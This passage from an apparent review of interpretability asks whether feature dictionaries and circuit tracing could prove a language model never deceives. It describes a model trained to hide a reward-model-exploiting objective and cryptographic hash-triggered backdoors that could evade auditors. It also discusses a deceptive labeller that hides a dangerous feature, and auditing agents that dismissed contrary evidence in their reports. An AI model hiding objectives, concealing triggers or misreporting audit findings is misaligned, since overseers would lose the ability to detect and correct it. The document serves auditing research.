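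The researchers found more sensitive latents for these topics, but some were less specific. The one that fired on the most neuroscience snippets seemed to respond to experimental methods in studies of human subjects. They suggest that several latents together represent a broad topic. One latent tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the neuroscience latent did not. But they could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way, and they thought the dictionary might not capture all of Claude's knowledge.

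Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using their labels. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages made the latent fire. They applied this test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents whose automated labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

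Most of the new passages that failed to activate a latent do not seem to have been bad imitations. People compared 62 such failures with real examples for the same latent, without knowing which kind of passage they were judging, and rated 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples. Genuine activating passages got that rating 83 per cent of the time.

Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million latents, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a narrower latent takes over some of a broader one's cases. The averages probably overstate the dictionaries' overall sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely to give 15 examples and latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples.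 In the largest dictionaries, this excluded 79 per cent of the latents.

Anthropic's results look much worse than these, partly because the two teams measured different things. Anthropic started from a label and looked for everything it covers, while Tian and colleagues started from examples and looked for close matches. When Tian and colleagues added automated labels to the instructions, the new passages activated the latents less often, apparently because some labels were too general. An auditor who works from labels therefore has to allow for both latents that can miss cases closely resembling their examples and labels that can cover cases the latents don't detect.

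### Strong and weak activations

Labels are mostly based on a latent's strongest activations, but most activations are much weaker. Critics have argued from Templeton and colleagues' charts that the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent occurs on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. If so, the label describes the latent only when it is unusually active.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that specificity falls as activations weaken, and give several possible reasons. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, or the latent might activate weakly on related ideas. The label could be slightly wrong, the SAE could have separated the features badly, or other features could be interfering. They are not very worried, because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also observe that setting weak activations to zero can improve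 specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* addresses a related concern, that scores are high only because researchers test labels on the strongest examples. When its team recalculated the scores on random passages, SAE latents still compared well with the alternatives. This supports SAEs as a method, but it doesn't show that a particular label fits a latent's whole range of activations.

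Ignoring weak activations is reasonable for most purposes but riskier in an audit, because a later layer adds up contributions from many latents. If the weights are similar, twelve latents at a tenth of their maximum can together contribute more than one at full strength. An auditor who knows only what these latents mean at full strength cannot interpret that sum.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

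Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good labels require a trained model at all. (Transformers are the type of network used for nearly all language models.) They trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia research models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
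- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and did the fuzzing test. In the largest model tested, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomized versions differed more in smaller models. On standard measures of reconstruction, the randomized versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control.

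A random network can give interpretable latents because it preserves some of the structure of its input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions $d_i$ with strengths $z_i$, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$:

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,d_i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx=\sum_i z_i\,(Wd_i).$$

The output is a sum of the same number of directions as the input, with the same strengths. If one direction stood for the word "bridge" before the multiplication, another direction stands for it afterwards, and an SAE may find that new direction. Its label would be correct, but it would describe the text, not anything the network had learned. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, and Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random layers with a ReLU may make the activations sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes to their main result.

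There are good replies to this criticism of SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues themselves found a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens each latent responds to. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while those in the randomized models mostly kept responding to one or a few. They also say that their results do not show that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

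So the result mainly shows a weakness in the scores. A label such as "the word *bridge*" can score very well in a network that cannot do anything, and an average score over many latents does not show how many labels are like this. An auditor needs to know what the model computes, which requires more evidence than a match between a label and some text.

### Meaning as use

Lewis Smith objects that such a match may be the wrong thing to look for. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, he argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Automated labelling instead assumes that each feature has a fixed meaning that someone can read from the text without knowing about the rest of the model.

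Labelling a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly can fail. One example is a loop counter, a variable that records how many times an internal procedure has run. It would be strongest on the problems that need the most repetitions, which might include a long sum, a complicated family tree and a contract with nested clauses. A labeller that read these passages would find no common subject and might return a vague label, such as "complex text", which would score badly. Yet a programmer who saw the procedure could describe the variable in one line.

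Smith claims only that nothing obvious prevents language models from having variables like loop counters, not that they do have them. He found a milder example in his own work on small Pythia models. In sentences with relative clauses, several latents tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging by the ordinary text that activated them most strongly, many of these latents seemed to have a more specific meaning, so labels based on that text would have missed their role in the circuit.

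A label can also be right but explain very little. A latent that fires on Arabic text might respond only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might respond to grammar as well. Either kind of latent could be labeled "Arabic text", but the second would take much more computation, and the two could behave differently on Arabic written in Latin letters.

Researchers can go beyond the text by steering with a latent or tracing which other latents it affects. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites earlier findings that label scores fall in later layers, possibly because features there are more complex or because understanding them requires examining their effects on the output. Studying these effects is a sensible remedy, but it changes the order of the work. If a feature's meaning depends on how the model uses it, auditors need to understand much of the circuitry before they can finish the labels.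 Enumerative safety is easiest to imagine in the opposite order, with the features labelled first and their connections studied afterwards.

### A thousand years of reading

About 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet are live, and that dictionary covers a single layer. If a person spent ten minutes on each live latent, reading examples and checking the label, the work would take two million hours, or about 1,000 years at 2,000 hours a year. At the same rate, a dictionary with a billion live latents would take about 83,000 years. When Templeton and colleagues compared random latents with neurons by hand, they looked at 50 of each.

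Ten minutes is not enough to measure sensitivity. Applying Anthropic's method to 12 million labels would require nearly two trillion ratings, and the snippets alone would total about 250 trillion tokens. Tian and colleagues' method is practical for 12 million latents because it needs only one language model request per latent, but it tests a latent against its examples, not its label.

Olah's main hope for reducing the labour is that features come in families. He points to neurons in earlier language models that seemed to represent "token X in language Y". With 50,000 tokens and 20 languages, such a family could have a million members, but a person could understand the pattern from one sentence. An auditor would still have to check that every member fits the pattern, since a single exception could be the dangerous feature. A program could do much of this checking if the family's weights follow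 a simple rule.

### Handing the work to AI

The other option is to let AI systems do both the labelling and the checking. Olah compares this to the proof of the four colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ). Mathematicians used a computer for the proof, and people cannot follow all of it. Olah admits to an aesthetic dislike of fully automated interpretability, but he worries more about whether auditors should trust the model that helps them. He thinks there may be ways around this, but that many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He would prefer people to do all of the analysis, though he accepts that this may not be enough. As a middle ground, he suggests that AI could speed up the research while people verify the important parts.

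If anything, the comparison makes AI labelling look better than it is. The computer in the four colour proof checked cases by exact rules, whereas a language model uses judgement to decide whether a passage is "about deception".

Recent systems rely less on judgement because they test labels experimentally. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four explanations of a latent, writes texts that should activate it if each explanation is right, and runs them through the model. It then accepts, rejects or revises each explanation based on the measured activations. One latent in a transcoder for a Qwen3 model (a transcoder is a close relative of the SAE) had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring dictionaries. The system tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". The correction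 matters to an auditor, who would otherwise expect the latent to activate on other negative contractions.

Han and colleagues compared the new labels with Neuronpedia's on ten latents from each of four layers in each of three models. They measured how often a text written from the label activated the latent. The new labels did better in every layer. The rate rose from 12 to 67 per cent in one layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, but only from 12 to 23 per cent in one layer of the Qwen3 model. Predictions of activations on existing text improved less, and in one case not at all. The experiment covered only 120 latents and used GPT-5 in every role, so it provides little evidence about rare latents or about mistakes that GPT-5 makes consistently.

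Others have built on the same idea. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that extract latents and then refine explanations against real activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a dedicated labeller, starting from Neuronpedia's labels and then using measured activations to teach it which explanations are better. Training on such measurements should improve labels, but it also rewards the labeller for doing well on that particular test, so auditors would need other tests that were not used in training.

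Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested agents on the reverse task. Given a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, an agent had to find the best latent for it among 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. It could write its own test passages and see which latents fired. The team ran ten agents on 20 concepts and compared their choices with latents chosen by experts:

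| Measure (the expert's score sets 100 for prominence) | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence among all latents that fire on the concept | 75.4 | 100 |
| Separating the concept from similar and unrelated text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Producing the concept when used for steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The best agents did nearly as well as the experts at finding latents that respond to the right text, but much worse at finding latents that affect what the model writes. This fits Smith's argument, since a latent that responds to a concept in text may do little to make the model write about that concept.

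The agents' mistakes are more worrying than their averages. Claude Opus 5 tested its Portuguese latent on an English translation and chose it even though it fired more strongly on the translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2 found that its latent for clinical symptoms fired at 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed this as negligible in its report. Other agents chose Portuguese latents that did not fire on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain, which they had not tested. The same agents can also work carefully. On another task, Opus 5 rejected a supposed "cat" latent after finding that it fired more strongly on "Copycat killer" than on sentences about cats.

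These errors are unintentional, and an auditor can catch many of them by having a program compare each report with the recorded activations. Tan and colleagues could identify them because they had kept the measurements and a separate set of test passages. A labeller that deliberately misled auditors would be harder to catch. It could give a dangerous latent a slightly too narrow label and choose only test passages that confirmed it. A second model could write the tests, but if both models had similar training, they might share blind spots or aims.

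People could check a random sample of the labels themselves. Checking 3,000 of 12 million labels, at ten minutes each, would take 500 hours. If they found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one label in 1,000 was wrong. That would be impressive for a labelling system, but it would still allow for nearly 12,000 wrong labels, and a dishonest labeller could hide a dangerous feature with just one.

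## From understood features to claims about behaviour

Even if researchers had a complete list of a model's features and understood every one, they would still have to work out what the features do together before they could claim that the model will never deceive its users. The fourth premise of enumerative safety is that researchers can derive this from the features and their connections, for every possible input.

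### Knowing about lies and telling them

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying in the real world. A latent for deception is evidence only that a model knows about lies, and a model needs that knowledge even to summarize a spy novel.

Steering gives some evidence that a model is able to lie. If researchers strengthen a feature and the model starts to lie, this shows that it can lie when someone interferes with its activations, but it might never do so otherwise. To learn whether it does, researchers need to know what normally activates the feature and what the feature then causes.

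The safety claim must therefore be about circuits, as Elhage and colleagues suggested. To rule out deliberate lying, an auditor would have to show that no path through the network leads from representing a statement as false to presenting it to the user as true. A path from the same representation to a villain's dialogue in a story would be acceptable, so the auditor would also have to tell the two kinds of path apart.

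### How circuit tracing works

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on finding such paths in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. The researchers replace the MLPs with something easier to read, a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rebuilding an activation. If $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the strengths $a^{\ell}$ of the latents at that layer and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

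$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Each latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. One latent can therefore replace several near-copies in successive layers, which greatly simplifies the circuits. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers.

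Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, since the others were too easy. Errors can also compound from layer to layer.

The researchers therefore make a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference back as an *error node*. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. This *local replacement model* produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

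With these parts fixed, the latents influence one another by simple addition. If a latent $s$ fires at strength $a_s$ and connects to a later latent $t$ with weight $w_{s\to t}$, it contributes

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to the total that determines whether $t$ fires. The *attribution graph* has a node for each active latent, input token, error and candidate output, and an arrow for each contribution. About a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can give millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the least influential parts, typically cutting the nodes to a tenth while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and researchers group nodes with related meanings by hand.

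One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph had a path from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a more direct path, so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the graph predicted how the original model would respond to a change.

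### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing such graphs of other companies' open-weight models. It likewise says that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

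Some of what is missing is in the error nodes. Nobody can interpret them, and they have no incoming arrows, so a path that reaches one ends there. The method also does not explain attention. It traces information from one token to another but does not show why the model moved it. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. This could be a serious omission for a safety audit, because a model that behaves differently when its input includes a sentence about being monitored might do so largely through attention.

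The local replacement model can also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point. The line $y=x$ is close to $\sin x$ near zero, but at $x=3$ the line is at 3 and $\sin x$ is 0.14.

Experiments on the original model help detect such mismatches. But the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check.

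### From one prompt to every prompt

Even a perfect graph would describe a single prompt. Let $h_t(p)$ be the total input to latent $t$ on prompt $p$, and let $e_t(p)$ be the part that comes from error nodes. Then

$$h_t(p)=\sum_s a_s(p)\,w_{s\to t}(p)+e_t(p),$$

where $s$ runs over the earlier latents and the input tokens. All three quantities on the right depend on the prompt. A different prompt activates different latents and leaves different errors. It also changes the weights, because $w_{s\to t}(p)$ includes the route through the attention layers. To claim that $t$ never fires, an auditor has to show that the sum stays below the threshold for every $p$.

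Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning that they show a mechanism operating in some context. A safety case needs proof that a mechanism operates in no context. The team's study of rhyming illustrates the difference. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these latents at the line break changed the rhyme, while changing them at other tokens had no effect. This is good evidence that Claude sometimes plans ahead. But the team found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right latents.

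Going through the possible cases one at a time is hopeless. The number of pairs of latents grows with the square of the number of latents, and the number of triples with the cube. If a hundred latents are active at one token, the number of sets they could form is far larger still:

| Latents | Pairs | Triples | Possible sets of 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 170 million | about $10^{140}$ |
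| 1 million | 500 billion | $1.7\times10^{17}$ | about $10^{442}$ |
| 30 million | 450 trillion | $4.5\times10^{21}$ | about $10^{590}$ |

Most of these sets of features never occur on any text, and most pairs probably do not interact in a way that matters. But to dismiss them, an auditor needs a reason that applies to all of them.

The transcoder's weights are the obvious place to look because they are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used these *global weights* to work out how the model adds small numbers. But they generally found them harder to interpret than the graphs because of interference between overlapping directions.

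Interference that is harmless on average can be large in the worst case. Suppose a latent fires when its input exceeds 1, and a million other latents connect to it only through interference. The weights of these connections are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a hundred random latents are active at strength 1, their contributions add up to roughly 0.1 in either direction, far too little to make the latent fire. If the hundred with the largest weights are active instead, their contributions add up to about 4, which is more than enough. Ordinary text will practically never activate that particular hundred together, so an auditor could test the model for years without seeing the latent fire by mistake. The auditor has to know which sets of latents can be active at the same time before claiming that the latent never fires by mistake.

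### Proofs about very small models

For very small models, researchers have turned an understanding of circuits into formal proofs. Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied transformers that read a short list of numbers and output the largest. The models had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. The team trained 151 of them from different random seeds and wrote 102 proof strategies. Each strategy is a program that takes a model's weights and calculates a number $b$ for which the team can prove

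$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{the model is correct on }x\big]\ \ge\ b .$$

A good proof is short, here meaning that the program needs little computation, and tight, meaning that $b$ is close to the model's true accuracy. Running the model on every input gives a perfectly tight bound. This is feasible for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, since there are only $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) of them, but impossible for a language model. The trivial bound $b=0$ needs no computation. Proofs between these extremes use knowledge of the mechanism to cover many inputs with one calculation.

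A simplified model shows how. Suppose the head gives each number $n$ a score of $2n$, divides its attention in proportion to $e^{\text{score}}$, and outputs whichever number receives more than half. The hardest case for a largest number $m$ is a list whose other three entries are all $m-1$. There $m$ receives

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+3}\approx0.71$$

of the attention. On every other list, the largest number receives more. This one calculation shows that the model is right on all 16.8 million inputs.

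A trained model would follow the rule only roughly. Suppose each score can differ from $2n$ by up to some amount, in a way that the auditor cannot explain. The proof then has to assume that these deviations always fall in the least favourable direction:

| Largest unexplained deviation | Inputs the proof does not cover | Accuracy the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 252 | 99.998% |
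| 1 | about 1 million | 94.0% |

The model might be right every time in all three rows, and the bounds differ only because of what the auditor doesn't understand. In the second row, the proof fails only for lists in which the other three numbers are all one less than the largest. The auditor could run the model on those 252 lists, and if it got them all right, that would prove the model is never wrong. Partial understanding can be enough when it leaves few enough unproved cases to test.

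Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off in their trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. Their main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. Whenever a proof approximates part of the model, it leaves an error with no visible pattern. The proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these worst cases accumulate from one step of the calculation to the next. They met this problem in models with one layer, while large language models have dozens.

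The task was also unusually easy to specify, because the largest of four numbers has an exact definition. A proof about deception in a language model would need an equally exact definition of deception. Without one, the proof's length and tightness would not matter.

### Training models to have simple circuits

Developers could also try to train networks to have simpler circuits. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models, trained on Python code, in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

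The researchers wrote simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when they fixed everything else at its average value. In the circuit for quotation marks, one early neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with equal predictive performance.

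Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers realized that a long list should dilute the signal, and they used this to construct inputs on which the model made mistakes. Auditors need predictions like this about unfamiliar inputs, based on reading the mechanism.

These are probably the most fully understood circuits in any language model, but they are circuits for chosen tasks. Fixing the rest of the network at its average shows that the circuit is enough for the task on the test examples, but not that the rest is irrelevant on all inputs. The models also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models gave a better balance between ability and simplicity, but the team struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team also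 trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, which could avoid rebuilding a frontier model from scratch, but those results are preliminary.

### Dangerous combinations of harmless parts

Some critics think enumerative safety has problems beyond scale. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, calls it "doomed from the start", mainly because he considers judging the danger of a single feature a "mis-specified problem". A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognizes dangerous guns. Similarly, a chemist who knows that each atom in a substance is harmless still knows little about the molecule. Segerie thinks the danger comes from high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness includes knowing the date,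 the location and what the user needs, and a model without this knowledge would be much less useful.

An audit of circuits answers part of this. Suppose that a coding agent has one feature for "these files are old" and another for "the user is in a hurry". Neither is dangerous, but a neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a_{\text{old}}+a_{\text{hurry}}-1)$$

fires only when both are on, and it might cause the agent to delete files without asking. An auditor who reads the weights can find this neuron and see what it does.

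Segerie considers the circuit version to be enumerative safety in other terms, with the same faults. One fault is that a system can do part of its reasoning outside the network. He borrows the example of a program that follows whatever a recipe book says. The network might contain only circuits for reading and following instructions, and the book would determine whether the program makes a cake or a poison. He also quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a factory-cleaning robot needs no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not contain a plan for doing so, but it might form one if an opportunity arose.

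An auditor could include the book in the input, since the claim is supposed to hold for all inputs. That helps if a single response can be harmful by itself, but harm can also build up over many steps. For example, an agent might make a thousand payments, each below the limit that requires approval, without any single response counting as a violation. The auditor would then need a claim about whole sequences of actions and how the outside world responds to each one, but the weights determine only the agent's actions.

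Lucius Bushnaq, who puts more hope in reverse engineering than Segerie does, debated him publicly in September 2023. He agreed that auditors should not expect to find a "lying component". A model may have parts for predicting and dealing with people, and lying is one of many things it can use those parts to do. He also thought most published interpretability work was poor. Neel Nanda's analysis of a small transformer that does modular addition was the only example he could think of that probably had the mechanism right.

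But he blamed this on researchers' choice of parts. He compared it to recording the transistors in a laptop and asking whether a particular one belongs to the web browser. A better method would first recover something like program code, and people could then study the browser and the operating system separately. The finished description would behave exactly as the network does but be much simpler. Researchers would know they had such a description when they could write a language model as an ordinary program, without training.

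Bushnaq expects such a description to exist because networks work on data they were not trained on. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with that many adjustable numbers could fit its training data but would fail badly on anything new, because it would amount to a lookup table. GPT-3 does not fail like this, so Bushnaq infers that what it learned is much simpler than its parameter count suggests. Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but replied that people might still be unable to understand a short description, and that some knowledge, such as memorized chess endgames, may not have one. Bushnaq answered that researchers could set memorized facts aside as a database and study the algorithm that decides when to consult it.

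The generalization argument gives good reason to expect structure in a network, but less support for a claim about every input. A network can generalize very well on ordinary text and still contain a rare exception, such as a secret trigger. The trigger may add little to the length of the description and would hardly affect performance on new data.

Bushnaq also wanted to use the results to learn what a goal is in mathematical terms, so that researchers could predict which goals a given set of circuits and instructions would produce. If a system has been told to make T-shirts and starts a business, a good theory should explain how the prompt and the circuits together gave it that aim. Such a theory would address Segerie's point about combinations, because its claims would be about the assembled system, but it does not exist. Segerie also doubted that a deceptive system must have any single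 clear goal, and the two did not reach agreement.

In a later review of his post, Segerie says that SAEs worked better than he expected and that enumerative safety "could represent an endgame for interpretability". He still finds it very unclear how anyone would make a safety argument from them. He doubts that researchers can reduce a model to a fixed graph of features, partly because some features may exist only while the model is running, and he thinks that SAEs could not exclude emergent behaviour. (He also argues that researchers should give other safety work priority, which is a separate question.)

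### What a model can do without representing it

Lewis Smith has a different objection, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can behave as though it followed a rule or pursued a goal without explicitly representing that rule or goal anywhere. Dennett calls this *tacit* representation, in contrast to explicit representation, such as a spreadsheet cell or a formula.

Some of a system's knowledge must be built into how it works without being explicitly represented. Suppose a chess player picks a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to pick a legal move on that board, and consulting a second mental board would raise the same problem. At some point, the system must be built to pick a legal move without consulting anything further. A network may have circuits that together produce legal knight moves without having a feature for the rule that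 knights move in an L-shape.

Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it ranks one move above another because of a search 200 moves deep, that ranking comes from the whole search. There may be an explicit record of the decision but not of the reasons for it. Similarly, many animals spread their genes through many separate habits without representing that aim.

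An auditor who proves that no feature represents a goal, such as gaining power, has not shown that the model does not pursue it. Smith suggests that circuits may be primary and features sometimes just a residue of them. If so, even a very long list of features would leave out part of the computation.

The objection is weaker against an audit of weights, because tacit knowledge is still in the weights. An auditor who could calculate the worst outcome over all inputs would not need any feature to represent the goal. Smith argues that nobody should expect to find the goal by reading feature labels. The auditor would have to derive it from how the circuits act together, and current methods are weakest at this.

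Another possible reply is to limit the claim to deliberate behaviour. Under Olah's suggested definitions, a model deceives deliberately only if it represents a statement as false, so a model that deceives only tacitly would not count. This limit makes the claim easier to prove but less useful, since a model could systematically mislead its users without meeting the definition.

How much of this applies to current language models is uncertain. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and he accepts that models represent many interesting things explicitly. But a language model that acts as an agent can search by writing out options and comparing them over many steps. The reasons for its final choice would then lie partly in the text it wrote.

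### Concealment that no auditor could detect

The most general objection, which comes from cryptography, is that an auditor could understand every part of a network and still be unable to work out which prompt makes it misbehave. The network could use a circuit to compute a hash of the prompt, a number that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and misbehave only when the hash matches a stored value. The auditor would see the comparison, but finding a matching prompt by trial would take around $10^{77}$ attempts with a 256-bit hash.

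In this case the auditor could still reject the model for containing such a circuit. In the stronger version of the argument, the circuit is disguised so well that nobody can tell it apart from ordinary randomness in the weights. More generally, deciding whether any input makes an arbitrary logical circuit output "yes" is a standard example of a problem with no known efficient method.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie's post, accepts that a deceptive model, perhaps no larger than GPT-3, could in principle hide its deception in this way from any auditor that would fit in our universe. But it argues that training doesn't tend to produce such models, because training finds networks that it can reach by gradual improvement, which are a special class. Similarly, no method can verify arbitrary programs, but engineers do formally verify some real ones, including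 operating-system kernels.

This reply is convincing for problems that arise by accident. A hash is useless until almost every part of it is right, so it is hard to see how gradual improvement would build one. The reply does not cover an attacker who writes the weights by hand or trains the model specifically to hide something. The essay's confidence also depends on the auditor having access to the training process, which a company that downloads a finished model usually lacks.

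The essay also explains how an audit might avoid the combinatorial explosion. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel, because small-scale details affect the large scale only through a few measurable quantities, such as strain and temperature. If networks have a similar *separation of scales*, a high-level behaviour such as deception might depend on only a few high-level variables. Perhaps only a couple of high-level behaviours are active at each token, and a monitor could check them with little compute as the model writes.

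Nobody has shown that language models have this property, and the essay presents it as a plausible story, but not as more than 50 per cent likely. It also describes complete understanding down to the level of neurons as neither likely nor desirable. A check on every token would be valuable even if no one could prove that it worked, but it would be monitoring and could not show in advance that the model will never deceive.

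## How feature dictionaries have done in safety tests

An incomplete dictionary cannot show that a model will never deceive its users, but it might help auditors find a problem they would otherwise miss. In 2024 there was little evidence that dictionaries did this. *EIS XIII*, a review of Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, criticized the company for presenting illustrative examples without yet showing that SAEs were competitive for diagnosing and debugging models. Researchers have since compared dictionaries with other tools on problems they chose in advance and on problems that auditors had to discover.

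### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which reports an auditing game much like the one Olah's team had played with image classifiers. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a harmful objective and hide it. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its objective concerned *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of a person. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reused the model and describe how its makers built in the objective. The makers first trained it on text that included invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, supposedly by a group at the University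 of Oxford. The paper lists 52 biases that all reward models are said to share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Someone who asked this model for an omelette recipe might notice that it included chocolate. It was harder to discover that the model added the chocolate because it was trying to get a high score from its reward model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this hidden objective.

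It is hard to tell from a game between people how much a dictionary helped, because four teams are a small sample, auditors differ in skill, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can play the same game any number of times. An agent could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13 per cent of the time. Agents often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on a new game.

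Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win using a dictionary from an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked those documents.

One explanation is that the SAE was a complicated way to search the training data. Another is that an SAE learns only concepts that appear often and directly in its own data, which is the problem of rare features again. Both explanations make the result less impressive, because a developer who has the incriminating documents can search them without a dictionary. Outside auditors can't train the SAE that works unless they have those documents too.

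### Detecting harmful requests

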